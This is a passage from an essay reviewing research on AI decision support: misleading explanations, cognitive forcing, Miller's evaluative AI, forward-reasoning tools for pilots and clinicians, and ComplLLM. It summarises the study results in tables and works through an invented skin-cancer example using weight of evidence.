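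An explanation has to give the reasons that actually produced the recommendation, as Baum and colleagues insist. But they also suggest building explanations from a simpler model that imitates the original, as LIME does. If such an explanation gives April's lack of experience as the reason when the real one was her race, it doesn't help Herbert know that he is discriminating, and it may make him more confident in rejecting her.

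Even an accurate explanation might list only April's university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues expect Herbert to recognise a historically Black college or a mostly Black neighbourhood and become suspicious. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had not been warned did not reject the flawed model, although many had experience of machine learning. If most managers would also miss the clue, blaming Herbert seems unfair, and the explanation may mainly give his employer someone to blame.

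## Support built around the person's own judgment

An explanation usually comes with an answer the system has already reached, so a manager like Herbert can only react to it. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann call this backward reasoning in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support* (2021). The system in effect makes the decision first, and then the person makes it again by working back from the answer to the facts. They add that decades of research on automation have found that people are bad at supervising a system that usually works. In forward reasoning, the person works from the facts towards a decision and the system helps along the way.

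### Making people think before they see the advice

The smallest change is to keep the recommendation but delay it. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people gave an answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

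The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each person worked with two of the study's designs, which also included one with no AI and one that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

| | Picked the right ingredient, all meals | Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong |
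|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled error recovery, though people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than they did without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's right answers. The equation for team accuracy implies that their success when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

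Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. But both groups became much better at the easier step of picking the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the claim that forcing mainly helps people who like thinking depends on requiring both choices to be right.

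Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Ratings of trust and of wanting to use the system fell significantly only among people high in need for cognition, who also gained the most from the designs.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still supports only the machine's answer. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

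Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. The tool may narrow the options to a few likely ones, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses an option to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then do the same for any other. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller intends the method for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time to explore the options.

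Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Each participant saw six facts about each house and one of three displays. Participants gave a probability for each price level, and the researchers graded these with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0).

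| | Recommendation with its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for and against all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Evidence about every option improved people's judgments without taking longer. Hiding the recommendation was not enough by itself, because people who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it. But the AI was wrong on half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with the AI less. The evidence also misled people about one expensive house, where it all pointed to a medium price and every participant chose that price.

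*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. The 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Participants in the evaluative group could click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against.

| | Brier score | Seconds per case |
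|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The Evaluative AI group had the worst average score, although the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = .154). Withholding the recommendation did not make its 91 users think harder about the case. Only 57 of them opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, users mentioned 1.6 facts on average, compared with 3.1 for people without AI.

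The number of possible answers may have mattered. Kornowicz's task was a yes-or-no question, so evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one, and the display was close to an ordinary feature attribution with the output removed. The task used by Le and colleagues had three possible answers, and participants could see when two answers had similar support.

### A doctor with two diagnoses

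Miller uses skin cancer as an example, and it shows what each kind of display lets a doctor do. Suppose a doctor thinks a spot on a patient's back is either basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads, or melanoma, which can spread and kill. The doctor must choose between urgent removal and the ordinary waiting list. The figures below are invented.

The doctor first gets a recommendation, "basal cell carcinoma", with a heatmap that covers the spot. The doctor can use the heatmap to check that the model relied on the spot and not on a ruler in the photograph, and to look again at the area it marks. But a doctor who suspects melanoma learns nothing about the evidence for melanoma, because a heatmap for that diagnosis might mark exactly the same area, as happened with the husky and the flute.

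The doctor then gets evidence on both diagnoses.

| Sign | Share of melanomas with it | Share of basal cell carcinomas with it | Ratio | Weight of evidence for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric shape | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Recent change of colour | 60% | 15% | 4 | +1.39 |
| Bleeding | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | −0.92 |

The last column uses the measure that Le and colleagues used for house prices. For a diagnosis *h* and a sign *x*,

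weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

Positive weights support the diagnosis and negative weights count against it. If the signs are independent of one another within each disease, the weights add up, here to +1.57, so the three signs together multiply the odds of melanoma relative to the other diagnosis by 4.8.

The doctor can now check each sign against the patient. If the spot bled only because a bag strap rubbed it, the doctor can ignore the bleeding, and the evidence for melanoma rises to 12 to 1. The doctor can also add information the model was not given, such as a parent's melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancers in this way.

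However, the table could mislead a doctor who reads only the weights. If basal cell carcinoma is nine times as common as melanoma among such patients, the weights change the starting odds of melanoma from 1 to 9 to 4.8 to 9, a 35% chance. A doctor who forgot the starting odds would put it at 83%. Basal cell carcinoma was therefore the more likely diagnosis, but the recommendation didn't show the one-in-three chance of the more dangerous disease. Without the bleeding, the chance of melanoma is 57%, which makes it the more likely diagnosis.

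A 65% confidence figure beside the recommendation would also have revealed the doubt, and in less time. But the doctor would not have learned from it that the answer depended on the bleeding.

### Help at earlier steps

Forward-reasoning support can also help people gather and organise facts before they have a diagnosis to test. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows pathologists the parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without estimating how likely a tumour is. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, since pathologists can check a false alarm with a brief look. Another design for sepsis suggests the laboratory tests that would most reduce doubt about how a patient will fare.

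Zhang and colleagues tested such support on 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport in simulated emergencies. One version of the system recommended up to three airports once something had gone wrong. Another gave continuous support, which marked possible problems at nearby airports from the start of the flight but never recommended an airport. A third combined the two, and a fourth showed the same facts without AI. Eight pilots used each version.

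In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the AI favoured Hanover without accounting for the other Hamburg flights that would divert there too. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering this traffic, as did four with continuous support, three with both and one without AI. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI, but with eight pilots per group the experiment could easily have missed other differences.

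Continuous support seems to have influenced some pilots even though it made no recommendations. It marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it. Many pilots with AI also considered the runway safe but found the red hard to ignore.

After an engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI did decide faster than those without it, by 85 to 119 seconds, though the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. In a medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations (p = .073), probably because they had already planned where to go. Pilots most valued having all the facts in one table, which even the version without AI provided.

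Recommendations did better in an experiment on emergency medicine. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, had 35 clinicians judge whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display organised the facts as they came in. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with facts and a recommendation as with no AI (p = .01). The display of facts alone did not help significantly (odds ratio 1.26, p = .33), but the two displays did not differ significantly.

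It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the recommendations. In about a third of decisions, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared. The final answers they chose before that point were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when no recommendation was due to appear, even though the screens were the same until then.

Other systems start from what the person has already written. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with ExtendAI, which built on the user's own reasons for a plan. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people with ExtendAI made fewer trades, ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios, and seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions. But they had to write out their reasoning first, and the recommending AI gave them more new ideas with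 less effort.

### Pointing out what the person has not used

A doctor with a long patient file and a model's risk score may not need the whole file summarised. The most useful lines are those that should change the decision and that the score does not already reflect. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to find them. In the notation used earlier for the value of information, with *Ŷ* as the existing recommendation and *S* as the findings the model lists, the training aims to increase

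*R*(*S*, *Ŷ*) − *R*(*Ŷ*)

The language model's reward is how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the findings and the recommendation than with the recommendation alone. Suppose a model estimates the risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, and the radiologist's report mentions fluid around the lungs. The language model earns a reward for mentioning the fluid if fluid makes heart trouble more likely and the risk score doesn't already reflect it, but earns nothing if the score does. To discourage invention, the language model gets no reward for findings that aren't in the report.

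Guo and colleagues tested the system, ComplLLM, with 232 people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of earlier raters as a recommendation.

| Added to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Another model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
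| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The direct prediction contained the most information, but people did no better with it. They seem to have needed something they could look for in the conversation. Everyone could already read the whole conversation, so the result also supports the earlier conclusion that an explanation can help real people without giving an ideal reader anything new.

Two physicians who reviewed six heart cases between them thought most of ComplLLM's findings made sense. But one noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems. Its training also discards findings that are rare in the data, and for some patients a rare finding may be the most important one. A doctor who gets used to reading only the selected lines would miss it.

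### When the AI would do better alone

Designs that protect people's own judgment can lower accuracy if that judgment is worse than the AI's. In the emergency experiment, clinicians were right on roughly two-thirds of decisions when a recommendation was available. The recommendations were right on three-quarters, so clinicians would have done better by waiting for them and following every one.

The results for house prices allow a rough estimate of where the benefit ends. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by 6.6. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then found the right price, the change would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than 76% of the time:

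20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) ≈ 0.76

This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, and they might not. Still, if a hospital has good evidence that a model outperforms its doctors on a certain kind of case, withholding the model's answer could harm patients. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the better choice for decisions made in large numbers. A hospital could also give recommendations for routine cases and evidence on each option when the model's confidence is low or the doctor has information the model lacks.

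### Whether the bottom line has already made the judgment

Whether the doctor should remove the spot urgently depends on the evidence for and against each diagnosis and on how much each outcome matters. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help with the latter. One reason a surgeon in the emergency experiment gave for distrusting the recommendations was that many such decisions "are based on values and not data".

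By the same rule as for the antibiotics, urgent removal at a 35% chance of melanoma is worthwhile if its benefit to a patient with melanoma is more than about 1.9 times the harm of a needless removal, including the delay for other patients. "Probably basal cell carcinoma" and "melanoma is a real possibility" are both true at 35%, but the first suggests the waiting list and the second suggests urgent removal. Displaying only one of them pushes the doctor towards one view of that trade-off. Similarly, the "bottom line" tutorial in the experiment made people who read it more suspicious of the ambiguous link.

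The objection applies most strongly to bottom lines that sort cases by what to do, such as "low risk" or "no action needed", because these already include a decision about the trade-off. A sentence such as "about one in three patients like this has melanoma" also simplifies the evidence but leaves that decision to the doctor, though its wording can still influence the choice through the framing effect.

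A system that gives no recommendation still contains value judgments. An evaluative tool that hides every diagnosis with a probability below 10% will hide a 5% chance of melanoma, which many doctors would want to act on. In the Hamburg scenario, someone had to decide how wet a runway must be to be shown in red. ComplLLM learned what counts as toxic from the majority vote of all the raters, so its findings could lead people away from the verdict they had been shown, which came from a smaller group. These choices are harder to notice than an instruction to operate, which a doctor can at least recognise and reject.

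Someone else can reasonably make the value judgment in advance. Carmakers decide which faults turn on the engine light, and most drivers are glad not to decide for themselves. A hospital could agree on a cutoff for urgent removal and publish it, which would help it treat similar patients alike. A preset cutoff is more of a problem when a software developer chooses it without telling anyone, or when it is applied to someone with unusual priorities, for example a frail patient who fears surgery more than the cancer.

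A system could instead make its recommendation conditional: "Remove urgently if missing a melanoma would be more than about twice as bad as a needless urgent removal." The doctor learns what the 35% means for the decision and can discuss the comparison with the patient. This takes longer, and many people would struggle to say how many times worse one outcome is than another. Some may not want to make that judgment. One pilot thought the system should provide only facts such as wind and fuel and leave the airline's preferences to the crew, while another wanted it to judge when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a safety limit.
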